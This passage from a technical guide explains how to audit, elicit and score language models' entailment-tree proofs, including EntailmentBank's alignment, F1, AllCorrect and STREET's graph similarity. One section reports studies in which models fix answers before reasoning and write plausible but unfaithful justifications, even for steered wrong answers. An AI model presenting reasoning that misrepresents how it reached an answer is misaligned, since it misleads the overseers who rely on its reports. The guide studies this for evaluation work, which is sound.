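A prover can fail to pass valid arguments, so a first-pass rate of about 20% does not mean that four-fifths of the experts' arguments are invalid. The hand check by Valentino and colleagues gives some idea of how large the undercount can be. Explanation-Refiner used the same three datasets and chose its samples by the same method. With GPT-4, it initially passed 36% of explanations in e-SNLI, 12% in QASC and 2% in WorldTree, while the human checkers judged about 63%, 25% and 39% valid. If the human verdicts are roughly right, the system missed nearly all of WorldTree's valid explanations.

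Translation errors affect longer arguments most, because one bad translation can break the whole proof. Suppose every argument were valid, and a model translated 80% of sentences well enough for the prover, with independent errors. An argument of seven sentences, slightly shorter than the average EntailmentBank tree, would then pass about 21% of the time. This is only an illustration, but it shows that translation errors alone could produce a rate like the one observed.

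The low rate shows that the experts' facts, as worded, can rarely be translated directly into a strict formal proof. Some of this is probably due to real gaps in the experts' arguments, since the hand check found many incomplete ones. The rate after repair doesn't show how much, because a repair may either add a fact that the experts left out or reword a sentence that the model had mistranslated. Stronger translation models would help separate these two cases, and the five models in the 2026 experiment are well behind the best available now.

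For an evaluator, the practical consequence is that a prover can point to steps worth reading, but people have to decide whether they hold.

### A practical audit

The sample should consist of whole trees, drawn separately from short, medium and long ones, because half of EntailmentBank's trees have only one or two steps. A hundred trees of average length contain about 320 steps. If 16 of those steps fail, the true failure rate is probably between 3% and 8%, though the range is somewhat wider if bad steps cluster in the same trees.

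Even a 5% failure rate is high for an answer key. If failures were independent, about 15% of average-length trees would contain at least one bad step. Every tree used for scoring is therefore worth checking. At two minutes a step, one reviewer could check a test set of 200 trees in about 21 hours, compared with the 67 hours it would take to write them.

Reviewers should see the premises and conclusion of one step without the rest of the tree, so that they don't borrow a fact from elsewhere. If the conclusion does not follow, they should write the weakest sentence that would make it follow. That sentence usually identifies the problem:

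| What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The missing premise is elsewhere in the tree | Connect it to the step |
| The missing premise is a true commonplace | Add it as a leaf if the guidelines call for such facts |
| A sentence has two reasonable readings | Reword it, or discard the tree if the step depends on the ambiguity |
| Only a false premise, or one that restates the conclusion, would help | Rewrite the step, or discard the tree if no sound rewrite exists |
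| The step holds in English but the prover fails | Leave the tree alone and correct the translation |

A second reviewer should check the verdicts independently. The two reviewers in the FOLIO audit at first disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether a formula was correct, and settled these by discussion.

When a dataset is too large to read in full, a language model can choose what people check first. Brunello and colleagues found that reviewing the formulas a model flagged could bring FOLIO's formulas to 90% accuracy after people had read fewer than 20% of them. Without the model's guidance, people would have to read over 76%. The method worked because the model rarely flagged a correct formula. Steps in ordinary English may be harder to judge, so the evaluator should first test the model on trees people have already checked. People should also read a random sample of the steps it does not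 flag.

After any repair, reviewers need to recheck the step above the repaired one, because a reworded conclusion is also a premise there. They should also record how many trees they discard at each length, since long trees have more steps that can fail, and discarding many of them would make the test easier. Reviewers should finish this work before anyone looks at the tested models' trees, because a reviewer who has seen a model's proof may repair the expert's tree to match it.

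## Getting a tree out of the model

Once the expert trees are ready, the evaluator can ask the model to produce its own. Without restrictions, a model could prove the volcano hypothesis from many different starting facts, in any number of steps and in its own words, and a program could match few of those proofs to the expert's. Evaluators therefore restrict how the model can build its proof, and every restriction changes what the score measures.

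### How much the model has to find for itself

Dalvi and colleagues test models under three conditions that differ only in the facts supplied. In all three, the model receives the question, its correct answer and the hypothesis that combines them.

| Condition | Facts supplied | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | The leaves of the gold tree | Combine the facts |
| Distractors | The same leaves among others, 30 sentences in all | Pick out the relevant facts and combine them |
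| Full corpus | WorldTree plus the science facts that annotators added | Search for the facts, pick out the relevant ones and combine them |

In the no-distractor condition, the model doesn't have to select evidence, so a low score means it combined the facts differently from the expert. Adding distractors shows how much the score drops when the model also has to select the evidence.

The full-corpus condition adds search, most of which was done by a separate program in 2021 because the corpus was too long for the model's input. The program retrieved 25 sentences for each question. On average, these included only 66.1% of the gold leaves, so the model could not cite the rest. Several thousand short facts would fit in a current model's input, which removes that limitation. The corpus also lacks the annotators' statements about the situation in a question, so the model has to derive those itself.

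A closed set of premises makes it defensible to score against a single gold tree. An average tree has four or five leaves, and a model that can use only those, or those and some 25 distractors, will seldom find a different set of facts that proves the hypothesis. A whole corpus allows many more proofs. If it contained both "ash blocks sunlight" and "volcanic ash keeps out the sun's light", a model could choose the second sentence and lose marks for a valid tree. For each question, Dalvi and colleagues therefore removed from the corpus the few sentences similar to the gold leaves. They acknowledge that these measures are not foolproof.

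A closed list restricts the choice of leaves much more than the way they combine. If every step joins two sentences, three leaves can form 3 different trees, four can form 15 and five can form 105. Most of these make no sense, but at least two of the three possible volcano trees do. A model that picks the wrong leaves from a short list has probably made a mistake, but the evaluator can be much less sure of that when the model picks the right leaves and arranges them differently from the expert.

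Dalvi and colleagues also trained a version of their model without the list. It receives only a question and answer and writes every sentence of the tree itself. They ran it on questions from another test set. In a hand-checked sample, about 35% of the trees were valid and had some content. About a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer. A model that writes its own premises can therefore do what an annotator can, which is to make the last step valid by restating the question and answer.

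### Asking for the tree

The notation from the volcano example, with labels such as "sent4" and "int1", makes scoring much easier. When a model cites "sent4", a program can match the label to a leaf. If the model writes the premise out, someone has to decide whether "plants need light to live" is the same leaf as "plants will die without sunlight". Labels also expose invented facts, because an invented fact has no label on the list. With free text, the model doesn't have to use an unfamiliar notation, but someone then has to convert its answer into a tree.

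The evaluator can teach the model the notation by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in the prompt. Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on 1,313 of their trees. Fine-tuning also teaches the annotators' habits, such as how much they put into one step and how they word a conclusion, so a model can match the gold trees more closely without reasoning any better. A few examples in the prompt probably teach less of this, so they are better for comparing models that haven't been trained on the dataset.

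The number of examples in the prompt affects the results unpredictably. Li, Wan and Sui (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, tuned prompts for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on a task that begins with listing the conditions in a logic question. The model scored 67 out of 100 on that part with one example, 75 with two and 71 with four. On the next part, breaking up written reasoning, three examples worked best. An evaluator should choose the number using questions outside the test set, then give every model the same prompt.

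A model can write the whole tree in one response, as T5 did, or build it one step at a time. Dalvi and colleagues also cut their trees into single steps and trained a model to take a hypothesis and write the premises directly below it. A user can then choose one of those premises and ask what supports it. Working in single steps lets the evaluator hide the rest of the list, so the model cannot use other facts from it. But something still has to choose which statements to combine next, and if a separate program does this, the score measures the model and the program together. Asking for the whole tree at once is the simpler way to test the model alone.

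### Recovering a tree from ordinary reasoning

An evaluator may prefer to let the model reason in prose first. The evaluator then splits the prose into statements and identifies which earlier statements each one depends on. Statements that depend on no earlier ones become the tree's leaves, and the last conclusion becomes its root.

A program can do this reliably when the language is artificial. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA from small hierarchies of categories, which a program turns into sentences with a simple grammar. One problem includes the facts that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to say whether Fae is not herbivorous, and explain why. The same grammar works in reverse, so a parser can turn each sentence of the explanation back into logic and check whether it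 follows from earlier ones. Each step then gets three labels:

- *Valid* or not. Concluding that Fae is a carnivore is valid. Adding that every carnivore is a cat is not.
- *Atomic* or not. An atomic step applies one rule once. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
- *Misleading* or not. A misleading step starts from premises in the gold proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. "Fae is a mammal" is true, but it doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

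The results are from 2022 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show why the labels need to be separate. On five-step problems with made-up categories such as "wumpus", 93.2% of the steps from InstructGPT, the strongest OpenAI model tested, were valid by the strictest definition. Yet its accuracy fell to chance when those problems listed their facts in the harder order. The first mistake in a failed proof was usually a misleading step, meaning a valid step down the wrong branch, and the further the model went down that branch, the less likely it was to return. Whether a step counts as misleading depends on the gold proof, which is not a problem here because each problem has only one.

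Saparov and He counted any sentence that the parser could not read as incorrect. This is reasonable when the model has eight worked examples to imitate, but ordinary prose would fail nearly every time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a method that is meant for less regular language and checks reasoning in stages with theorem provers. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reaches the right conclusion on a ProofWriter problem through a chain of reasoning that does not support it. The method requires translating the prose into logic, so a bad translation can still make a good step fail.

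The 2025 LLMSR shared task, which Li, Wan and Sui entered, used language models for the extraction instead. The organisers supplied logic questions and a small model's reasoning. Each team's system had to list the conditions in the question, divide the reasoning into statements, pair each statement with its evidence, and judge whether the evidence supported it. Each pair amounts to one step of an entailment tree.

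This proved difficult with only 24 annotated training examples. Li, Wan and Sui came fifth, using Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. In the final test they scored 75.3 for conditions, 47.3 for statements, 20.2 for statements with the right evidence, and 11.6 for statements with the right evidence and verdict. Most of the loss comes before the system judges anything, although they conclude that logical judgement is the bottleneck. The winning team reports in *A Language Model-Based Pipeline for Structured Reasoning Data Construction* (2025) that adding rules about the expected structure and fine-tuning its model substantially improved extraction.

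If an extractor as weak as the fifth-placed system converted a strong model's prose into trees, the results would mostly reflect the extractor's performance. Current models should extract far better, but people still need to check their trees against a sample converted by hand.

Scientific papers are harder still, because scientists leave much of their argument unstated. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) tested ten models on recovering the reasoning behind the central idea of each of 70 papers from *Nature Communications*. The model receives a paper's introduction, about 31 sentences on average, and a list of claims taken from the introduction and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. It must return a graph that leads to a single final conclusion, adding unstated premises where needed, and label each step as deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (inferring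 an explanation for something observed).

These papers have no expert tree, so three language models vote on whether each step follows. Their joint verdict agreed with people in more than 88% of a hand-checked sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode scored highest, with 41.4% of steps correct, and GPT-4o scored lowest, with 15.8%. A second measure, coverage, is the share of the central idea's key terms that appear in correct steps. Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were correct.

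All ten models are now well out of date. According to the paper's main text, the three judges were also among the models tested, so they may have given higher scores to arguments in their own style. Without an expert tree, a high score cannot show that a model recovered the scientists' own reasoning, because the model could have built a different argument for the same idea.

### What to do with malformed trees

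*ARCHE* also shows how often models break a strict format. A script checked each graph for faults such as cycles, disconnected statements, more than one final conclusion or wrong labels, and sent faulty graphs back to the same model with a list of what to fix. It sent back between 53% and 83% of first attempts, depending on the model. Many steps still broke the labelling rules afterwards, and Li, Liu and colleagues counted those steps as wrong.

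The ranking depends on whether malformed steps count as wrong. Among well-formed steps only, GPT-4o got 57% to 63% right, depending on the type of inference, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 57% to 60%. With malformed steps counted as wrong, GPT-4o scored 15.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%. An evaluator should report both figures, because the first makes a model that seldom produces a well-formed step look better than it is, and the second marks a model down for mishandling an unusual notation in which, for instance, every deduction needs exactly one rule and one case.

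Simple precautions make unreadable output less common. In 16% of Li, Wan and Sui's development cases, Llama 3 8B wrote output that a program could not read. The rate fell to 2% after they put every example answer inside a marked code block and told the model to return only valid JSON, a common format for structured data.

In an entailment tree, the most serious structural fault is a cycle:

```
sent2 & int2 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight;
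sent4 & int1 -> int2: Eruptions can kill plants;
int2 -> hypot
```

Here the model uses int2 to prove int1 and int1 to prove int2, so it has proved neither. Other faults are less serious. Dalvi and colleagues found unused conclusions in 2 of the 50 imperfect trees they examined. In a separate sample of steps, the conclusion repeated one of the premises in 41% of the failures.

The evaluator needs a rule for each fault before seeing any results. The right rule depends on whether the score measures overlap with the gold tree or the validity of the model's own tree:

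| Fault | When matching the gold tree | When judging validity |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | Score zero and keep the question in the total | Count as no proof |
| Cycle | Mark every step in the loop wrong | Reject any conclusion that depends on the loop |
| Unused conclusion | Count it as an extra, wrong step | Ignore it and judge the rest |
| Invented leaf | Mark the leaf and the step that uses it wrong | Judge the step, and check separately whether the leaf is true |
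| Conclusion that repeats a premise | Count it as an extra, wrong step | Remove it and judge the rest |

If the model invents a leaf, evaluators should check it, because it may be common knowledge that the expert should have included. It still breaks the rules of a closed task. Every model should get one chance to repair a malformed tree, with a message that identifies the fault but gives no hint about the content. Evaluators should report the scores from both before and after the repair.

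### Whether the tree shows how the model reached its answer

In the standard task the model starts with the answer, so its tree is a justification of that answer. The evaluator can withhold the answer and ask for the tree first, but the model may still settle on an answer before writing the tree. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push models towards a wrong answer, the models wrote arguments for it. Some of these arguments had false premises, some had conclusions that did not follow, and many had both faults. Limiting the tree to a closed list of facts should make false premises harder to introduce, so a tree that defends a wrong answer is more likely to contain an invalid step.

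Researchers can test whether the written steps matter by changing one and checking the effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school maths problems, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the output continued with the right figures and didn't mention the error. Wrong answers rose to 22.3% on exam-style knowledge questions and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration made little difference. Changing numbers rarely led to wrong answers on the easy maths, but did so 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic.

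Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a classifier that uses the model's internal activity with a second language model that sees only its written reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the classifier could predict the final answer long before the second model could, so the model was still writing out deliberation after it had apparently settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 the two sets of predictions improved at almost the same pace.

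This is a problem for tests built on school science. A current model can answer most of EntailmentBank's questions from memory, so they are among the cases where its written reasoning is least likely to have produced the answer.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had improved the answer. On average, the answer settled around the midpoint of the reasoning, and later sentences barely affected it, even when the model appeared to be rechecking its work. When the answer settled depended more on the type of model than on the task. One Gemma model usually settled within the first quarter of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B took between 43% and 68% of it. If the same holds for proofs,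 the steps of one tree can differ in how much they contributed.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to editing an entailment tree. They had 12 models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric or a list of answers to sub-questions, that fully determines the final decision. They then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. On the fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their original structures 72% of the time on average, but agreed with both the original and edited structures only 49% of the time. The average gap between these two rates was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected a mistake.

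A model can be right to ignore an edit. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on a task where it had to trace a short computer program and give its output. Its answers were consistent with its own traces 74% of the time, but it passed both checks only 16% of the time. The model still had access to the program, and a model that recomputes the answer from the program will rightly disagree with a false trace. The result shows that the model did not need the trace, not that it reasoned carelessly.

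A model's written steps matter more when it has no other route to the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of facts about made-up words, so that memory could not help. Each fact led to the next, and the model wrote down every stage. Changing a written stage switched the answer to the one the change implied in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the model's internal representation of that stage, and leaving the text alone, did so in 76.9%. Editing text therefore somewhat overstates how much a model's own computation depends on its written steps. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the internal replacement switched the answer in 54.8% of cases, falling to about 30% on the longest chains.

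These results are good evidence that a model can rely on its written steps to reason, and equally good evidence that an evaluator cannot assume it does. Most of the evidence comes from open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot see the raw reasoning of those stronger models, but the parts researchers have recovered suggest a further problem for tree matching. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. EntailmentBank's guidelines require the elementary steps, so a full tree from such a model will contain sentences it wrote because the format required them.

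Anyone running such a test on entailment trees should first ask the question with no facts. If the model still answers correctly, removing a leaf probably won't change its answer, and that result is not evidence about the tree. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that corrupting the last third of a maths solution lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended by stating the answer. With that line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the last line, and this copying nearly disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. An entailment tree ends in a hypothesis that contains the answer, so the hypothesis also has to be removed from both the prompt and the tree.

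Changing a fact is more informative than removing it, because the evaluator can predict a particular new answer. Suppose the evaluator tells the model to reason only from the listed facts, and replaces "Plants will die without sunlight" with "Plants will grow faster without sunlight". A model that uses the fact should now answer that eruptions can make plants grow faster. Changing the leaf colour in the distractor about plants should not affect the answer. To test the written tree instead of the input, the evaluator changes an intermediate conclusion, such as "Eruptions block sunlight", and makes the model continue from there.

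Removing a leaf instead tests whether the model will produce a proof that the supplied facts do not support. Once the evaluator removes the fact that plants die without sunlight, the remaining volcano facts do not prove the hypothesis, and the model should report that. If it returns a complete tree anyway, it is fitting an argument to a predetermined conclusion. The test works even when the model can answer correctly without the supplied facts, provided the evaluator has checked that no distractor can fill the gap.

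## Scoring a model's tree against the expert's

Once the model has returned a readable tree, a program can compare it with the gold tree. Dalvi and colleagues published a procedure for this along with EntailmentBank. The procedure matches the model's conclusions to the expert's, then scores the leaves, the steps, the intermediate conclusions and the whole tree.

The same small invented example will serve for every measure below. The hypothesis is that the handle of a spoon will get hot, and the model can choose from five facts:

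| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| s1 | The spoon is made of metal |
| s2 | Metal conducts heat |
| s3 | The spoon is standing in the soup |
| s4 | The soup is hot |
| s5 | Soup is a kind of liquid |

The expert uses the first four and leaves s5 out:

```
s1 & s2 -> i1: The spoon conducts heat;
s3 & s4 -> i2: The spoon is standing in something hot;
i1 & i2 -> hypot
```

The model uses s5 in place of s4:

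```
s1 & s2 -> p1: The spoon can conduct heat;
s3 & s5 -> p2: The spoon is standing in a liquid;
p1 & p2 -> hypot
```

The model's second step is valid because soup is a liquid, but its last step is invalid because a liquid heats a spoon only if the liquid is hot.

### Matching up the conclusions

Leaves are easy to compare because both trees take them from the same labelled list. Conclusions are harder. The model words them itself and can list its steps in any order, so its first conclusion may correspond to the expert's third. Dalvi and colleagues match conclusions by the leaves beneath them and ignore the wording at this stage. To compare two sets of leaves, *A* and *B*, they use the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

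$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The alignment then runs as follows:

1. For every conclusion in both trees, collect all the leaves that support it, directly or through other conclusions.
2. Compute the Jaccard similarity between each of the model's conclusions and each of the expert's.
3. Match each of the model's conclusions to the gold conclusion with the highest similarity. If several tie, take the first.
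4. If a conclusion shares no leaves with any gold conclusion, match it to a blank.
5. Rewrite the model's steps, replacing its labels for conclusions with the matching gold labels.

In the example, p1 and i1 both have the leaves s1 and s2, so their similarity is 1. The leaves under p2 are s3 and s5, and those under i2 are s3 and s4. They share one of three distinct leaves, so their similarity is 1/3. Since p2 shares no leaves with i1, it is matched with i2.

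Matching requires no minimum similarity, so one shared leaf can be enough for a match. The matching also doesn't have to be one-to-one. If a model takes two small steps where the expert took one, both of its conclusions may match the same gold conclusion.

### Leaves and steps

The leaf score compares the set of leaves in the model's tree, *M*, with the set in the gold tree, *G*. *Precision* is the share of the model's leaves that belong to the gold tree, and *recall* is the share of the gold leaves that the model used. *F1* combines the two:

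$$P = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M|} \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model can't get a high F1 by citing every sentence. If it cited all 30 sentences when the gold tree used four, its recall would be 1 but its precision only 0.13, for an F1 of 0.24. In the spoon example, the model's tree and the gold tree have four leaves each and share three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

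For the step score, the program compares the rewritten steps with the gold ones. A step counts as correct only if its whole set of premises matches, in any order:

```
s1 & s2 -> i1       matches
s3 & s5 -> i2       does not match
i1 & i2 -> hypot    matches
```

Two of the three steps match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or about 0.67.

The last step earns full credit even though one of its premises, p2, came from a step the program marked wrong. The alignment gave p2 the label i2 because the two share s3, and the program then compares only labels. Here it rejects the second step, which is valid, and accepts the last one, which does not follow. If the model had written "The spoon is standing in something hot" for p2, the second step would have been invalid and the last one valid, but the step score would still have been 0.67.

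If the model had also replaced s3 with a sixth fact, p2 would share no leaves with the gold tree and would match a blank, so the last step would fail as well. Leaf F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and step F1 from 0.67 to 0.33.

### Intermediate conclusions and BLEURT

The wording of the conclusions matters only for the third score. For each aligned pair, the program must check whether the model's sentence means roughly the same as the expert's. "The spoon can conduct heat" should count as a match for "The spoon conducts heat".

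Dalvi and colleagues use BLEURT, a language model trained to rate how close one sentence is in meaning to another. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *STREET* that its ratings agree with human judgement better than those of BLEU and ROUGE, older measures that count shared words and phrases. A higher BLEURT score means a closer match, but the scores have no natural unit, so someone has to choose the score at which two sentences count as equivalent.

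EntailmentBank uses a BLEURT threshold of 0.28. Dalvi and colleagues labelled 300 sentence pairs by hand, used some to choose the threshold and tested it on the rest, where it achieved an F1 of 89%. They also report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80. If those figures apply at the threshold, 88% of the pairs that people consider equivalent pass, and so do 20% of the pairs that people reject.

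Those error rates are tolerable in an average over many sentences, but they are a problem when every sentence in a tree has to pass. An average tree has about two conclusions below the root. If BLEURT's errors were independent, a model that got both right would pass both only about 77% of the time.

The threshold is also specific to BLEURT-Large-512, and other versions of BLEURT need their own. Even with BLEURT-Large-512, it is worth labelling a few hundred pairs from the models under test to check the threshold, because models that weren't fine-tuned on the expert trees will probably word their conclusions less like the experts do. The labelled pairs should include near misses such as "something hot" and "something cold", which share most of their words.

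Intermediate precision is the share of the model's conclusions that pass, and recall is the share of gold conclusions matched by a model conclusion that passes. F1 combines them as before.

### AllCorrect

Each of the three F1 scores has a strict counterpart, *AllCorrect*, which is 1 if F1 is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. The overall score for a tree is the product of the three:

$$\text{Overall} = \text{AllCorrect}_{\text{leaves}} \times \text{AllCorrect}_{\text{steps}} \times \text{AllCorrect}_{\text{intermediates}}$$

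The spoon tree fails on leaves and steps, so its overall score is 0. A tree with one wrong leaf gets the same overall score as a tree with nothing right.

The leaf term is redundant because the steps contain the leaf labels, so a model that gets every step right also gets every leaf right. The overall score tests whether the model reproduced the expert's structure and whether BLEURT accepted every conclusion.

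### What the released code adds

Dalvi and colleagues don't explicitly say whether the hypothesis itself counts as an intermediate conclusion. They define intermediate conclusions as new sentences, which suggests that it doesn't, but the released code appears to count it.

The hypothesis must count as an intermediate conclusion, unless Dalvi and colleagues produced their reported scores with different code from Amazon's copy of the EntailmentBank scorer. Amazon published this lightly modified copy in 2022, and its notes describe the changes as support for further measures and small improvements to scoring in the full-corpus condition. The code calculates recall by dividing the number of gold conclusions that the model matched by the total number of gold conclusions, or by 1 if there are none. If the hypothesis did not count, a gold tree with a single step would have no intermediate conclusions,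 so its recall, intermediate F1 and overall score would all be 0 however good the model's tree was. Yet in the distractor condition, Dalvi and colleagues report an intermediate F1 of 95.2% and an overall score of 79.3% for the 87 test questions with one-step gold trees.

Counting the root as an intermediate conclusion inflates the intermediate score. The model receives the hypothesis as part of its input, so the root of its tree has the same wording as the root of the gold tree and nearly always earns a point. In the spoon example, if BLEURT accepts p1 and rejects p2, intermediate F1 is 2/3 with the root and 1/2 without it. In one-step trees, which make up a quarter of the test set, the root is the only conclusion. An evaluator measuring how well a model words its own conclusions should leave out the root, and therefore the one-step trees.

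The code also differs from the paper on averaging. According to the paper, the F1 scores are "micro-averaged", which normally means pooling the steps from all the trees and computing a single F1. Amazon's copy computes an F1 for each tree and takes the mean, so a one-step tree counts as much as a ten-step one.

Averaging F1 over trees can give a very different score from pooling all the steps. Suppose a model gets the only step right in one tree and two of ten in another. The mean F1 is 0.6, but pooling the steps gives 3/11, or 0.27. The published results confirm that the code averages over trees. Dalvi and colleagues break down step F1 by tree length in the distractor condition, and weighting those figures by the number of questions gives 41.4%, exactly the overall score they report. Weighting them by the number of gold steps gives roughly 28%. Anyone reporting an F1 score should therefore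 specify the kind of average, and preferably give separate figures for short and long trees.

### Counting edits instead

Another approach, used in Ribeiro and colleagues' STREET benchmark, is to score the model's proof by how much it would have to change to match the expert's.

STREET combines five sets of questions, 19,096 in all by the paper's own table, with about 151,000 reasoning steps:

- ARC, for which it takes over EntailmentBank's 1,840 trees.
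- SCONE, in which a series of actions changes a small world of beakers, people or shapes. A program extracted these proofs, which account for 86% of the steps.
- GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, two collections of maths word problems. Annotators took the existing written solutions and marked which statements each line depended on.
- AR-LSAT, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. Annotators wrote these proofs from scratch.

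Hand annotation took about six minutes a step, about the same as in EntailmentBank. The annotators agreed far more than they did on the tax opinions, with a kappa of 0.79 on whether one statement supports another. One likely reason is that the maths problems came with the statements already written, so the annotators only had to connect them.

STREET's proofs are *reasoning graphs*, which are looser than trees because one conclusion can support several later ones. The model also has to choose the answer itself, without a hypothesis to start from. *Graph similarity* then counts the edits that turn the model's graph into the gold graph. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one statement (a *node*) or one link from a premise to a conclusion (an *edge*), and each edit costs 1. If δ is the smallest number of edits that does the job, and *N* and *E* are the nodes and edges of the model's graph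 (*p*) and the gold graph (*g*), the similarity is:

$$sim = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\max(|N_p| + |E_p|,\ |N_g| + |E_g|)}$$

If the model's answer is wrong, the similarity is 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a different rule for each kind of question to decide whether two statements match. For SCONE, the statements must be identical. For the maths problems, they must contain the same set of numbers, so "Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May" reduces to 48, 2 and 24. For ARC and AR-LSAT, they use BLEURT with a threshold of 0.25, which is slightly more lenient than EntailmentBank's.

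Each spoon tree has seven nodes and six edges, 13 parts in all. To turn the model's tree into the expert's, one edit replaces s5 with s4. If BLEURT rejects p2, a second edit replaces p2 with i2, and the similarity is 1 − 2/13, or 0.85. If BLEURT accepts p2, only the first edit is needed, and the similarity is 0.92.

These figures depend on counting the replacement of one fact with another as a single edit. A program that deleted s5 and its edge and then inserted s4 and its edge would count four edits instead of one. Even with p2 accepted, the similarity would fall from 0.92 to 0.69. A published score should come with its edit rules or, better, the scoring code.

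Finding the smallest number of edits is slow for large graphs, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation. It can overestimate that number, which makes the similarity score too low.

The score depends on the denominator too. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, a 2025 benchmark on data structures such as search trees, also converts edits into a score, but it counts only nodes and divides by the combined size of the two trees. Two trees of the same shape can then never score below 0.5, even if they have no labels in common, because relabelling every node takes only half as many edits as there are nodes in the two trees combined. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

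STREET's formula has a milder version of the same problem. A tree with the spoon tree's shape and hypothesis but four irrelevant leaves and two irrelevant conclusions would take six substitutions to repair, so its similarity would be 1 − 6/13, or 0.54. STREET's rule about wrong answers removes some of this unearned credit, but the rule has no effect in EntailmentBank's standard task, where the model already has the correct answer.

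### What each score rewards

The table scores three versions of the spoon tree. The first is the one above, where BLEURT rejects p2. The second uses the right four leaves but pairs s1 with s3 and s2 with s4, which can still make a valid proof. The third gets only the shape and the hypothesis right. In the second and third, BLEURT rejects both conclusions below the root.

| Score | One wrong leaf | Right leaves, paired differently | Right shape only |
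|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Step F1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate F1, counting the root | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Overall AllCorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graph similarity | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

**Leaf F1** measures how closely the facts a model chooses match those the expert chose. It is the score to report when testing whether a model can pick out relevant evidence from among distractors or from a whole corpus. It is nearly useless in the no-distractor condition, because every available fact is a leaf in the expert's tree.

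**Step F1** measures how closely the model's grouping of facts matches the expert's. Comparing it with leaf F1 helps locate a failure. If both scores are low, the model is mostly choosing the wrong facts. If leaf F1 is high but step F1 is low, the model has the right facts but combines them differently from the expert, and someone has to read a sample of its trees to find out whether those differences are mistakes.

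Intermediate F1 gives credit for conclusions that resemble the expert's, regardless of which premises the model drew them from. If the model had written "The spoon is standing in something hot" for p2, its intermediate score would have been perfect despite the invalid step. A fairer test of wording scores only conclusions that rest on exactly the same leaves as their gold counterparts, which in the spoon tree means only p1.

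Overall AllCorrect is the best main score to report, because it's hard to reproduce an expert's entire proof by luck. A failure is much weaker evidence, since any departure from the gold tree causes one. The score is also uninformative on long trees when every system fails. The 2021 model scored 0 on all 51 test questions whose gold trees had six or more steps, and a somewhat better model could easily have scored 0 too.

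**Graph similarity** changes even when a model gets only slightly closer to a long gold tree, so it is useful for comparing two versions of the same system. Its absolute value means little because a tree can earn so much credit for its shape alone. It is higher than step F1 in the table, but this isn't always the case. In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs* (Zheng, Malon and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's best results on EntailmentBank were 0.36 for leaves, 0.18 for steps and 0.16 for graph similarity. Extra or missing steps lower graph similarity quickly because each one adds edits for its own nodes and edges.

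An evaluator who reports graph similarity should also report the share of proofs that are well formed and a human score for comparison. *ExplaGraphs* (2021), an earlier benchmark for explanation graphs, lists the share of well-formed graphs separately from its edit distance. To get a human score, Ribeiro and colleagues gave experts the correct answers to 100 of the test questions, had them write their own graphs, and scored those against the gold graphs in the same way. The experts scored somewhat lower on AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT than on the other tasks, mainly because those questions have several good explanations. On such questions, a model with an imperfect score may be doing no worse than a second expert would.

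## Where partial credit misleads

Reference matching can give almost no credit to a valid proof and high marks to one containing a step that no reader would accept. People who have read the trees by hand have shown roughly how often these errors happen, and an evaluator can correct a score by reading the trees in the same way.

### A valid tree that groups the facts differently

Hong and colleagues show an EntailmentBank question about the phases of the moon. The hypothesis is that the full moon is the phase that follows the waxing gibbous, and the relevant facts, slightly reworded, are:

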